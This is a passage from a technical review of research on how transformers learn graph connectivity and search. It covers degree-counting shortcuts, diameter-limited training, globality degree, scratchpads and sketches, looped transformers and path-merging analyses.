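
Suppose the network falsely connects two nodes in some graph. Since all the weights are non-negative, nothing later in the network can cancel the false connection, and it reaches the output. Tracing the calculation backwards shows that only a few nodes and edges produced it, at most 12 nodes for a two-layer network. We can copy these nodes and edges into a new graph and arrange the other nodes as a long chain. The new graph has the required diameter, and the network still makes the false connection.

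If the network never gives such a score on any graph, a node's information can spread only through overlaps within its own component, and each layer at most triples the distance covered. After L layers, two nodes 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart still get a score of zero, so the network misses their connection.

The proof needs enough nodes to build the new graph, and 23 are enough for two layers. It does not cover the 20-node graphs in the main experiment, but the measurements agree with it. Two-layer disentangled networks trained on 24-node graphs judged connected pairs with at least 99% accuracy only up to distance 9. With three layers and 64-node graphs, the limit was 27. Ordinary two-layer transformers also had a limit of 9, but with a threshold of 95% accuracy. Ye and colleagues did not force the weights to be non-negative in these runs.

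These measurements cover only pairs at a finite distance, which are all connected, so they detect missed connections but not false ones. A network can therefore do well on them and still fail on the two chains by predicting that the chains are connected to each other.

### A path part and a degree part

Ye and colleagues then look at networks in which every layer treats all nodes alike, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the output. They prove that, with non-negative weights, each n by n block of W must be a multiple of the identity matrix plus a multiple of a matrix of 1s. For one layer and eight nodes, W has 256 entries, but only eight of them can vary independently.

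Ye and colleagues trained networks of one, two and three layers from random weights without any such constraint, and all of them ended up near this form. The weights of a trained network can therefore be divided into two parts with different effects.

The identity tables, which form the path part, compare each column of one node with the same column of another. Two nodes get a score only if both have a nonzero entry in the same column, as in the hexagon example, so this part computes powers of the adjacency table and never joins separate components.

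The tables of 1s form the degree part. They multiply every entry in one node's row by every entry in the other's, so the score is the product of the two row sums. A row sum in the adjacency table is the node's degree plus one. Two nodes with four edges each get a score of 25, and two isolated nodes get a score of 1. The score doesn't depend on whether a path connects the nodes. When the layer adds up rows weighted by these scores, the entry for nodes i and j becomes the row sum of i multiplied by the number of two-step walks that start at j. Ye, Fu and colleagues point out in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, an earlier version of the paper, that deeper layers do the same with longer walks. This is still a form of edge counting, because a node with many edges nearby has many walks starting from it.

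A high score from the degree part is good evidence of a connection on random graphs, but on the test graphs it is no evidence at all:

| Graph | Degree part, nodes in the same component | Degree part, nodes in different components |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 27 | no such pairs |
| Two triangles | 27 | 27 |
| Two cliques of ten | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The table gives the entries that one layer produces before dividing by n. In the cliques, each node has a row sum of 10 and 100 two-step walks, so the degree part predicts a connection between nodes in different cliques as strongly as between nodes in the same clique. The same is true of two chains for nodes away from the ends. In both test graphs, 100 of the 190 pairs are disconnected, so a network that predicted every pair was connected would get 47% of pairs right and no graph entirely right.

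### How the data decide which part grows

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. In the analysis, the network's score for a pair becomes a predicted probability q that the pair is connected, and a higher score gives a higher q. The earlier version of the paper writes out how the loss changes when the degree part grows a little:

change in loss = α × (sum of D over disconnected pairs − sum of D × (1 − q)/q over connected pairs)

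This is an average over the training graphs, where D is the amount by which the pair's score rises and α is a positive constant. Training shrinks the degree part if the average is positive and enlarges it if the average is negative. Each disconnected pair counts against the degree part with a fixed weight. Each connected pair counts in its favour with a weight that falls as q, the network's prediction for that pair, rises. The weight is 9 at q = 0.1, 1 at q = 0.5, and about 0.01 at q = 0.99.

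The balance shifts during training. At first, q is low for all connected pairs, so the benefit of raising scores is large. The path part and the degree part both grow, because each raises the scores of nearby connected nodes. In a one-layer network trained on 8-node graphs with an edge probability of 0.2, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the network predicted the easy connected pairs well, so they contributed almost nothing to the sum.

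The rest of training depends on which graphs remain difficult. In the two-triangle graph, all connected nodes are one step apart, so the path part already scores them correctly. Enlarging the degree part would only raise the scores of the nine pairs that lie in different triangles, all of which are disconnected, so training on this graph shrinks the degree part.

In a chain of five nodes, the two ends are four steps apart, so the path part of a one-layer network gives that pair a score of zero whatever its parameters. The pair's q is close to zero and its weight in the sum is very large, and only the degree part can raise its score. The chain has no disconnected pairs, so nothing in it penalizes a larger degree part. Training on any connected graph whose diameter exceeds the network's reach therefore enlarges the degree part, and a training set with many such graphs produces a network that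 relies on degrees.

Ye and colleagues prove both directions, but their proof that the degree part disappears is weaker than their proof that it grows. For connected graphs beyond the network's reach, growth follows directly from the formula if the degree part starts at zero. The proof of disappearance assumes that the penalty from disconnected pairs outweighs the benefit from connected ones. Training by gradient descent can then settle only at weights with no degree part. The assumption seems plausible for graphs within reach, since the benefit shrinks as q approaches 1, but Ye and colleagues do not derive it from the edge probability or the diameter.

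The clear-cut case, a connected graph with a diameter above the model's limit of 9, must also have been rare in the main experiment. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, only two or three graphs in a hundred have no isolated node, and even fewer are connected with a diameter that large. Training must have favoured the degree rule mainly because of disconnected graphs with one long component, where the two sums have opposite effects. The theory does not determine the outcome for those graphs without calculating the sums.

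In the one-layer experiment, the weights changed as predicted. The path part's share of the weights rose throughout training, while the degree part's share rose and then fell, but not to zero. The finished network was a mixture of both parts.

### Training only on graphs within reach

The analysis suggests a simple remedy of removing every training graph whose diameter exceeds 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues tried this first on the one-layer network, whose reach is 3. When they trained it only on graphs of diameter 3 or less, the path part's share of the weights rose to nearly 100%, and the degree part never became established.

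They then varied the cut-off and tested the networks on two separate chains of length 2 or 3.

| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (below the network's reach) | solved | failed |
| 3 (equal to its reach) | solved | solved |
| 4 (above its reach) | poor | poor |

These results held only for certain edge probabilities. With a cut-off of 3, the network learned the path part when the probability was between about 0.10 and 0.32.

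The network fails with a cut-off of 2 even though one layer can cover three steps and nothing in the training data favoured the degree rule. If no two connected nodes in the data are more than two steps apart, weights that cover only two steps can be right on every training graph, so the network doesn't have to learn the third. The training data therefore need graphs exactly at the three-step limit and few graphs beyond it.

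Ye and colleagues trained networks on different mixes of graphs within and beyond the limit, then tested each network on two chains. With a small share of graphs beyond the limit, the networks still got every test graph right, even though their weights retained a trace of the degree part. Predictions were perfect as long as the path part made up more than about 90% of the weights, measured by squared size. Below that, accuracy on individual pairs fell roughly linearly with the path part's share.

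The remedy also worked on the ordinary transformers that had failed at the start. Ye and colleagues trained the same two-layer network on 20-node random graphs, but removed all graphs with a diameter above 9. This network solved the two-chain test, which the network trained on unrestricted graphs still failed, and did better on two cliques. The clique result helps check the explanation because cliques have a diameter of 1 and are very different from the long, sparse graphs that the filter removes. If the same degree rule caused both failures, removing those graphs should improve performance on cliques too.

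The theory does not explain why additional layers failed to help in the original experiment. A graph of 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19, and a three-layer network has a reach of 27, so none of the graphs were long enough to cause the supposed problem. Ye and colleagues argue that depth alone does not produce the algorithm, because training also needs graphs whose diameter equals the network's reach, and a diameter of 27 takes at least 28 nodes. This is only part of an answer. The one-layer network trained with a cut-off of 2 did solve chains of length 2, so one might expect a three-layer network to handle chains no longer than those it had trained on.

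The need for graphs at the limit would also make the remedy impractical for deep networks, if the finding holds for them. A ten-layer network has a reach of 59,049 steps, and a graph with that diameter has at least 59,050 nodes, which is too many for any practical training set.

### What the assumptions leave open

The proofs assume non-negative weights. An ordinary network might use negative weights to cancel a false connection, so the limit of 3ᴸ is not proved for it. The evidence for ordinary networks is the measured limit of 9 for two layers.

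Because the input is the adjacency table, each node starts with a complete list of its neighbours. A language model that reads a graph as a list of edges must first collect each node's neighbours from different places in the text, which takes additional layers, so the 3ᴸ limit does not apply to it without adjustment. Ye and colleagues also leave out written intermediate steps so that they can study what the layers do by themselves.

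The number of nodes is fixed as well. A network trained on 20 nodes has 20 input columns and cannot accept a graph with 21. The experiments therefore test only whether a network handles differently shaped graphs of the same size. In the disentangled transformer, one could copy the few independent numbers in the weights into a table for a larger graph. The model could still handle diameters of at most 3ᴸ, so graphs with larger diameters would need more layers.

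Repeating a trained layer is one way to get them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a transformer that applies a single attention layer repeatedly, so the number of repetitions can increase after training. They also used connectivity on a fixed number of nodes. The input is a smoothed version of the adjacency table, P, and each repetition again triples the number of steps covered. They prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, training settles on a single number γ, and the state after t repetitions is

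E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

where E is a table in which every entry is 1/N, for N nodes. If γ is 1, the network computes pure powers of P. If γ is below 1, each repetition also moves the result towards E, in which all pairs of nodes look equally connected.

The exponent grows so quickly that even a γ slightly below 1 matters. With γ at 0.99, the part that depends on the graph keeps 88% of its weight after three repetitions but less than 3% after six. Training produces a γ below 1 whenever the training graphs contain structure that the network has not resolved by its last repetition, because moving towards E reduces the remaining error. The degree part has a similar origin, since in both cases the network compensates for paths it cannot follow with a guess that ignores the graph.

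As a result, extra repetitions improve accuracy at first and then reduce it. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three repetitions on eight separate chains of four nodes and tested it on two separate chains of sixteen. It got every pair right with six repetitions, but missed connections with fewer and joined the two chains with too many. Three repetitions cover 27 steps, and a sixteen-node chain requires only 15. But this network counts a pair as connected only if its score exceeds half of a normalised value, so it needs more repetitions to even out the scores along the chain.

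Training with more repetitions brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range that works, but it also makes training harder. From one starting point, networks with up to four repetitions reached the best solution, while those with six or eight barely improved with the same amount of computation. Starting with γ closer to 1 removed most of this difficulty, although such a network is already fairly good before any training. The proofs assume an unlimited supply of training graphs and a simpler form of attention than ordinary transformers use.

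Chains may also be difficult for a reason unrelated to reach. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers had near-perfect accuracy on grid graphs, but on graphs made of separate chains their test error kept growing during training. The paper suggests that a transformer can place a grid's nodes in a low-dimensional space, where their positions show which nodes are joined by a path, and that separate chains probably have no such simple arrangement.

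## Can networks learn the task when the data offer no shortcut?

Filtering random graphs by diameter, as Ye and colleagues did, makes counting edges less useful. But node degrees still vary in the remaining graphs and give clues to the answer. A stricter approach is to train on graphs without such clues. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) did this with graphs written as text in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, and Lotfi and colleagues later did it with pictures.

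### An 80% score from two nodes

Abbe and colleagues first trained a transformer on random graphs. It had about 10 million parameters and a design like that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each graph had 24 nodes and 24 directed edges. Given a list of the edges, the network had to decide whether a path led from one named node to another. Half of the pairs had no path between them, and the rest were split equally among distances of one, two, three and four edges. After about 2,000 training steps, the network was right on about 80% of new examples.

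The network recognised every connected pair but only about 60% of the unconnected ones. Abbe and colleagues found a simple rule that behaves almost the same way. The rule answers "not connected" if no edge leaves the first node or no edge enters the second, and "connected" otherwise. It is right on about 82% of the examples. In almost every case where the network answered "not connected", one of these two conditions held. A rough calculation gives a figure similar to the network's 60% on unconnected pairs. In such a graph, about 36% of nodes have no outgoing edge and about 36% have no incoming edge, so at least one condition holds for about 59% of random pairs.

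They then tested the network on graphs made entirely of rings, again with 24 nodes and 24 edges. The two named nodes were either on opposite sides of a ring of four, six or eight nodes, or in two separate rings half that size. Every node in a ring has one edge in and one edge out, so the rule always answers "connected". The network also answered "connected" every time, scoring 50%. Distance cannot explain the failure, because the connected pairs were at most four steps apart, as in training.

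Random graphs also make it hard to test long searches. Abbe and colleagues measured distances in random graphs of 128 nodes and found that they stay short compared with the number of nodes, because a graph with many edges is well connected and one with few edges splits into small pieces.

### The cycle task

The cycle task, in which 2n nodes form either one ring or two rings of n, avoids both problems. The two cases are equally common, and each question names two nodes. If there is one ring, the nodes are opposite each other, n steps apart. If there are two, the nodes are in different rings. Degrees and edge counts are the same in both cases, and n sets the length of the search.

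When n is 3, the graphs are a hexagon and two triangles, and seeing only two edges does not help to tell them apart. Each graph has 15 possible pairs of edges, of which 6 share a node and 9 do not. Three edges can be enough, because 6 of the 20 possible sets of three in the hexagon form an unbroken path, which the triangles cannot contain, and 2 of the 20 in the triangles form a closed ring of three edges, which the hexagon cannot contain.

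The same holds for any n. A set of n − 1 edges is too small to close a ring of n, so in either graph it consists of open chains, and each arrangement of chains is equally common in both. Sets of n edges can distinguish the two graphs, but few do when n is large. In a ring of 14 nodes, only 14 of the 3,432 possible sets of seven edges form an unbroken path.

### Globality degree

Abbe and colleagues generalize this observation with a measure called the globality degree, the number of input tokens needed to get usable information about the answer. The full definition assumes that the number of times each token occurs is also known, and it treats information as usable if it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of the input length. For the cycle task, the globality degree is at least n.

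The definition includes the counts because a transformer can get them very easily, by averaging its tokens and ignoring their positions. Whether a string of n bits has an even number of 1s depends on every bit, but the number of 1s can take only n + 1 values, so a network could learn the right answer for each.

In the random graphs, a network can make a good guess from the two nodes named in the question and the number of times each node's name appears. For example, a name that appears only in the question belongs to a node with no edges. In the cycle task, every node appears in exactly two edges, so these counts don't distinguish one node from another.

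A high globality degree makes learning hard because training improves a network through small corrections, each of which must make the answers slightly better. If no small group of tokens is related to the answer, a network that has learned part of the pattern does no better than one that has learned none. Lotfi and colleagues expect the amount of training needed to grow roughly as the number of tokens raised to the power of the globality degree.

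The training runs are consistent with this. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers of about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on the cycle task, with 512 new graphs at every step. The number of steps each network needed to reach 95% accuracy rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest network failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 steps, or about 51 million graphs.

The network probably did not fail because it had too few layers. Opposite nodes in a ring of 14 are seven steps apart, and two attention layers can cover nine steps when the input is an adjacency table. This network had six layers, although it needed some of them to collect each node's edges from the list.

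### A conjecture and a theorem

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow. "Efficiently" means that network size and training time grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The conjecture applies to transformers that start with random weights and random position codes and let each token draw on both earlier and later tokens. It excludes data in which one input is so common that the network could memorise it, or in which a few dominant features determine the answer.

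They prove one half of the conjecture, that high globality prevents learning, for a variant of the cycle task. The graph has n levels of three nodes each, called a, b and c. Edges lead from each level to the next, and from the last back to the first. The edges between two levels can match up their nodes in six ways. The graph is either three rings or a single ring, and the single ring occurs two-thirds of the time. A path that starts at a and goes once through all the levels ends at a if there are three rings, and at b or c if there is one.

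The proof relies on the fact that the order of the levels matters. Suppose the edges after one level exchange a and b, and the edges after the next lead from a to b, b to c and c to a. A walk starting at a ends at c. If we swap the two sets of edges, the walk ends at a.

Training a network with random position codes treats every order of the levels alike, so if it could find the answer for the true order, it could find the answer for any reordered version equally well. There are exponentially many reordered versions, and their answers are almost unrelated, so a correction that helps with one helps with almost none of the others. Abbe and colleagues show that the network's weights therefore end up almost the same as if it had trained on random answers.

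The theorem covers any network whose size and depth grow no faster than a fixed power of n, so a larger network or longer training would not remove the barrier. However, it applies only to large graphs, because it limits the advantage over guessing to a power of n multiplied by 2^(−n/12). The factor 2^(−n/12) is one-half at n = 12 and about one-thousandth at n = 120, so the failure observed at n = 7 does not follow from the theorem.

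The trained networks also differ from those in the proof because their position codes changed during training and each token could draw only on earlier tokens, as in most language models. Abbe and colleagues note that this restriction on tokens can make some tasks easier, because the first few outputs depend on only a few tokens. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) leaves extending the proof to such networks for further research.

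The same paper reaches a similar conclusion about the cycle task by a different argument. To solve the task, a transformer with a fixed number of layers, in which each attention head picks out a single token, must write out a number of intermediate steps that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. The two theories disagree about whether a transformer can learn to tell if a string has an even number of 1s. According to the conjecture, some transformer could learn this from the counts. In the experiments in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, transformers without written steps consistently failed, though this does not rule out success with a different setup.

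### Three kinds of scratchpad

A scratchpad is a series of intermediate steps that a network writes before its answer. Abbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds by how much guidance the network gets on what to write.

An agnostic scratchpad lets the network write anything before its final answer. Because the network still learns only from that answer, the theorem extends to this case with nearly the same proof, and the extra room for working does not remove the barrier.

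With an educated scratchpad, the training examples include the correct steps. For the cycle task, the steps follow the edges from the first named node until they reach the second or return to the start. Suppose one ring has the edges a>x, x>q and q>a, the other has n>y, y>t and t>n, and the question is whether a and t are connected. The network learns to write a, x, q, a and then 0, for "not connected". To write each new node, it needs only the current node and the two ends of the edge that starts there. The globality degree falls from at least n to 3, and in the experiments the network learned the task easily as n grew.

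However, this network failed on walks longer than those in training, although it soon became perfect on the training distribution. Abbe and colleagues kept every graph at 24 nodes and 24 edges and changed only the number of steps in the walk, from 6 in training to 12 in testing. The training walks took 6 steps either because the start node was in a ring of 6 or because the second node was 6 steps away in a ring of 24.

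An inductive scratchpad solves this by letting each step depend only on the question and the previous step. Abbe and colleagues hide all earlier steps from the network's attention and renumber the positions so that every step appears in the same place. The network then only has to learn to find the edge that starts at the current node and write down where it leads.

With the inductive scratchpad, the network's input doesn't show whether it is on the third step or the eleventh, so the step number cannot affect what it does. With an ordinary scratchpad, the eleventh step is at a position that no training example reached, and the network can also use the number of steps already written to decide when to stop. In the experiment, the network with the inductive scratchpad also solved the longer walks. The method has limits on other tasks. When Abbe and colleagues trained a network on strings of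 up to 30 bits to check whether a string has an even number of 1s, it worked for up to about 50 bits. At 55 bits, the results depended on the random starting weights.

A ring is also an unusually easy graph for this method. Each node has only one outgoing edge, so the network needs to track only the current node. In a graph with branches, it would also have to track which nodes it has visited and which it still has to check. The experimenters chose what each step should contain and hid everything else, so the result shows that a transformer can learn one step of a given procedure and repeat it, but not that it can discover the procedure.

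*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* tests written steps on graphs with branches. Its four-layer networks had to decide whether one node can reach another in random directed graphs without cycles. In one version, they learned to write out a full breadth-first search, with a pointer to the search's current place in the queue. On five-node graphs, networks with and without written steps both scored about 90%. On larger graphs, up to 35 nodes, the networks that wrote out the search were nearly perfect, while those without written steps did no better than guessing.

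The networks may have failed without written steps partly because of the training settings. They learned from 64 examples at a time, and Abbe and colleagues found that some of their own tasks were impossible to learn with fewer than 256 at a time.

### Rings, strings and mazes as pictures

Lotfi and colleagues turned the same idea into image datasets. In the cycles dataset, straight lines join 2n dots placed at random on an invisible circle, so that no three dots lie on one line. The strings dataset hides the dots and replaces the lines with smooth curves, which gives one or two tangled loops.

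The maze datasets have a rectangular and a circular version, with a blue start cell and a red end cell. For each maze, the program generates a perfect maze and picks an end cell far from the start. It then adds one wall, which splits the maze into two parts of roughly equal size. This wall blocks the path from start to end in half of the mazes and lies off the path in the other half. Every 32-by-32 rectangular maze therefore has 1,024 cells and 1,022 openings, so a network cannot use these counts to tell whether the maze is solvable.

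Lotfi and colleagues compared these pictures with ordinary ones by hiding random parts of each image during both training and testing. They used a vision transformer, which reads an image as patches, pretrained on images from the internet. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the network still did well with 90% of the patches hidden. On rings with 12 nodes, it could not learn the task once 30% or more were hidden.

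Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the network needs about 70% of the patches to get even minimal information about the rings. This figure describes only what the network could learn. A careful viewer could probably still solve many of these pictures, because a straight line continues behind a hidden patch.

Vision transformers with 22 million to 632 million parameters were then trained to answer directly from the picture, using a million images for each task. None did better than guessing on rings of 24 nodes, strings with 20 hidden points, rectangular mazes of 32 by 32 cells or circular mazes with 16 rings. Pretraining on internet images helped with small rings but not larger ones. Commercial models that can read images also did little better than guessing on the harder pictures.

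Without earlier training, the vision transformers could not learn even 12-node rings, which the small text transformer learned. They may have had trouble recognising the lines, but the data may also explain the difference, since the text transformer saw new graphs at every step while the vision transformers reused a fixed set of images.

### Learning that spreads from a start node

Lotfi and colleagues then trained the networks to draw as well as answer. In the simplest version, called a single-frame sketch, the network outputs its answer and a copy of the picture with one part coloured. For rings and strings, the coloured part is the loop through the rightmost node, and for mazes it is everything reachable from the start. With this addition, large enough networks learned the rings and both kinds of maze perfectly or nearly so, but not the strings.

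The sketches the network made during training show how this happened. At first, it coloured only the rightmost node. Later it also coloured that node's two neighbours, and then about two more nodes at each stage. In the mazes, the coloured area spread outward from the start cell. The training data contained only finished sketches, so the network had no examples of working outward to copy.

The globality degree offers an explanation. Finding the rightmost node's neighbours takes only a few patches. Once the network can colour every node within k steps of the rightmost node, colouring those at k + 1 steps takes only a few more. Each stage makes the sketch more accurate and so reduces the training error. With only a yes-or-no answer to learn from, the error doesn't fall until the network has traced the whole ring.

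Theorists had already proved a similar effect for products of variables that are each 1 or −1. A network cannot efficiently learn a long product of such variables when the target is that product alone, but it learns the product quickly if the target also includes the shorter products that lead up to it.

The outward spread happens during training. The trained network still produces its whole sketch in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which may limit how far it can trace.

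### One sketch or many

An inductive sketch, like an inductive scratchpad, breaks the work into repeated steps. The network takes a picture and returns an answer, a signal for whether to stop, and a new picture with a slightly larger coloured area. Its next input is the new picture, without any earlier ones. Each step colours at most two more nodes in a ring, or all maze cells up to 10 steps further away. In half of the training cases, the input was a picture the network had drawn, so that it would learn to handle its own small errors. With this method, networks learned every task, including the strings, and smaller networks were often enough.

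The two methods differ most on cases harder than those in training. Lotfi and colleagues trained on rings of 12 nodes and tested on larger ones. For mazes, they kept the grid the same size but made the paths longer. In training mazes where a path joined the start and end, the two were 10 to 30 steps apart, while in the test mazes they were almost as far apart as the maze allowed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

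| Task | Single sketch, as in training | Single sketch, harder cases | Step by step, as in training | Step by step, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 100.0 | 64.8 | 100.0 | 88.2 |
| Rectangular maze, 24 by 24 | 100.0 | 54.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Circular maze | 100.0 | 63.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 |

The single-sketch networks would pass any in-distribution test, but they do little better than guessing on mazes with longer paths. The step-by-step network is nearly perfect on rectangular mazes with longer paths. It needed at most three steps to reach the end cell in training, so it must be repeating its step more times than it did then. The mazes are the same size as those in training, so this result does not show that the network could solve larger ones.

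The average of 88.2% on the rings is well short of an exact method. Errors might build up as the network redraws the picture, or the network might have trouble recognising lines in a more crowded image. The experiment does not separate these possible causes.

Further runs on the rings help explain why working step by step is better. One network saw the same intermediate pictures in training but had to produce them all at once. It also scored 64.8% on the larger rings, so the extra training signal does not account for the improvement. Most of the gain comes from reusing one step. The step-by-step network scored 80.9% without the signal for when to stop and 85.2% without practice on its own drawings.

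### Why random graphs can still teach connectivity

In contrast to these failures, Ye and colleagues' two-layer transformer solved the two-chain test after training on random graphs of limited diameter. More generally, Abbe and colleagues see no conflict between such failures and transformers' good results on connectivity in GraphQA, because connectivity in random graphs can have a low globality degree. Three differences between the experiments probably explain why Ye and colleagues' network succeeded, though nobody has tested them against one another.

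Most importantly, random graphs contain easy cases. Ye and colleagues' network had to judge every pair of nodes in each graph, and many connected pairs are only one or two steps apart. The network can learn these first and then build on them, much as the sketches spread outward from the start node. The cycle task has only one question per graph, and the connected pairs are always n steps apart.

Abbe and colleagues tested the effect of easy cases by training the small text transformer on a mixture of cycle tasks with n from 2 to 7. It learned them in order of size and began to beat guessing on n = 7 within 30,000 training steps, whereas it had failed to do so in 100,000 when every graph had n = 7. It reached high accuracy slightly faster when they introduced the sizes one after another, and faster still when they let it forget the smaller sizes as it moved on. Written steps were still far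 more efficient than any of these schedules.

The theorem applies to networks trained only on hard cases. A network could still learn to follow paths on easier graphs and then solve the hard ones, as happened in the two-chain test.

The input format also differs, since Ye and colleagues' transformer starts with each node's neighbours already collected, while the cycle task gives a list of edges. Changing the format alone would probably not remove the barrier, because each row of a ring's adjacency table contains only two edges. By the same counting argument, a network would still need to combine about n/2 rows to learn anything about the answer.

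Finally, Ye and colleagues' graphs were all of one small size. The barrier concerns how the amount of training needed grows with the size of the graph, and a network with enough training can still learn the task at any one size. The small text transformer learned the cycle task for n up to 6 without easier examples or written steps.

Easy cases are not always enough for a network to learn the task. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, transformers struggled on separate chains, even though these also contain many pairs of nodes one or two steps apart.

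## Does a transformer that learns to search graphs keep the skill on larger or different graphs?

The rings that Abbe and colleagues used contain no shortcut, but they also have no branches, so a network never has to choose between routes. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on graphs with branches and designed the data so that shortcuts would not help.

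The network receives a directed graph without cycles, a start node and a goal node, and has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. For example, the edges might be 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, with start 8 and goal 6. Node 8 has edges to nodes 3 and 4, but only node 3 leads to the goal, so the answer is 3. A path always exists, so the network never has to decide whether the goal is reachable.

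### Building graphs that need a long search

Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps a network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. It is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest other path that leaves the start and stays separate from that one, whichever is shorter. In the example both have two steps, so the lookahead is 2. If every wrong branch is short, a short search rules them all out, so the problem is easy however far away the goal is.

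Saparov and colleagues made ordinary random graphs by placing the nodes in a row and drawing one to four edges into each node from earlier ones. Most of the resulting problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and in graphs of 41 nodes a lookahead above 6 almost never occurs. A network that searches a few steps and otherwise guesses will therefore get nearly all of the problems right.

Their "balanced" generator starts from the lookahead instead. For lookahead L, it lays a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and adds wrong branches of L or L + 1 edges. This alone would leave new clues, since the start would be the only node without an incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, and extra nodes with up to three edges in each direction. Finally, it shuffles the node numbers. Every lookahead is equally common in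 the training data.

### Accuracy on new shapes and longer searches

Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes from each generator. One generator makes only stars, in which several separate chains lead out from the start. They also trained one network on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new graphs.

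| Training graphs | Random graphs | Stars | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 14 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Stars | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

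The network trained on random graphs would do well on any test drawn from the same distribution, but its accuracy drops sharply between lookaheads 4 and 5, even though its training data included a few graphs with lookahead 5. Accuracy rises to about 50% at larger lookaheads only because a 41-node graph has room for just one wrong branch of 14 or more steps, so a guess is right half the time.

The network trained on the full balanced data handles all three kinds of graph almost perfectly. But its training included every lookahead, so only the last row tests longer searches. The network in that row was 99% accurate at lookahead 13 and 96% at 14, then fell to 84% at 15 and to chance by 17. The skill carried over to graphs of a different shape, but only to searches a step or two longer than the longest in training.

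None of these networks could process a larger graph, because the input had a fixed length of 128 tokens and a fixed set of node numbers. The experiment therefore tests longer searches on graphs of the same size and does not measure generalisation to larger graphs.

### Sets that grow from layer to layer

Saparov and colleagues next examined how the trained networks search. They proposed that the token for each node holds a set of nodes reachable from that node, and that each layer merges these sets, a method they call path-merging.

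In a chain of eight nodes, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8, each node starts with a set that contains only itself, and in the first layer it adds the next node. In later layers, each node copies the set of the furthest node it has reached and adds it to its own.

| After layer | Node 1 has copied from | Set at node 1 | Set at node 3 | Set at node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | node 2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
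| 2 | node 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | node 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| 4 | node 5 | 1–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

Node 1 reaches the end of the chain, seven steps away, in four layers. If the graph had a fork at node 1, the network could then choose the neighbour whose set of reachable nodes contains the goal. The reach doubles with each layer after the first, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built network, so six layers could cover 32 steps, more than any lookahead possible in a 41-node graph.

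To check whether the networks work this way, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered node numbers and positions in the input to see what each important weight depended on, and linked the results into a diagram of the computation for each of 2,000 inputs. They counted an input as explained if a series of merges connected every node on the correct path to the position where the network gives its answer.

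Path-merging explained 92% to 99% of inputs for the network trained on the full balanced data, depending on the lookahead, and at most 5% for an untrained network. In one network the layers also copied over the distances in the table, with the first two layers copying from one step away, the third from two steps and the fourth from four, though the sets ran backwards from the goal. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, some layers seemed to search forwards and others backwards.

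This is good evidence that merging happens, but weaker evidence that it determines the answer. For the network trained on random graphs, path-merging explained 88% of inputs at lookahead 5, where the network was right only 26% of the time. For the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, path-merging explained 84% of inputs at lookahead 19, where accuracy was 50%. Evidently a network can merge along the correct path and still answer wrongly. The analysis also discards attention operations that are neither merges nor copies, so it could miss a heuristic that works alongside them, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge.

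The analysis also suggests why the skill stopped at lookahead 14. Even in the network trained on the full balanced data, only 69% to 86% of merges combined the largest sets available. With more layers than the training graphs needed, a network could make smaller merges and still get every training example right. The same thing happened to Ye and colleagues' one-layer network when no training graph reached its limit.

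### Larger graphs, larger models and written searches

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size from 8 to about 50 nodes, with 14 random initializations per size. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on its training data within 236 million examples. The share of successful runs fell almost to zero as the graphs grew.

On graphs of up to 31 nodes, networks with 0.9 million to 60 million parameters showed no clear relation between size and the amount of training they needed, though the larger ones reached an early plateau sooner. Networks with the position codes and left-to-right attention of current language models had the same trouble. All these networks were tiny by commercial standards and failed to learn within a fixed amount of training, and Saparov and colleagues do not rule out that much larger models would succeed.

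Saparov and colleagues then trained networks to continue a written depth-first search, one node at a time. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size up to 47 nodes, which fits the theory that writing out steps reduces the number of layers needed. But learning became harder as graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but no less computation in total, because each example took more.

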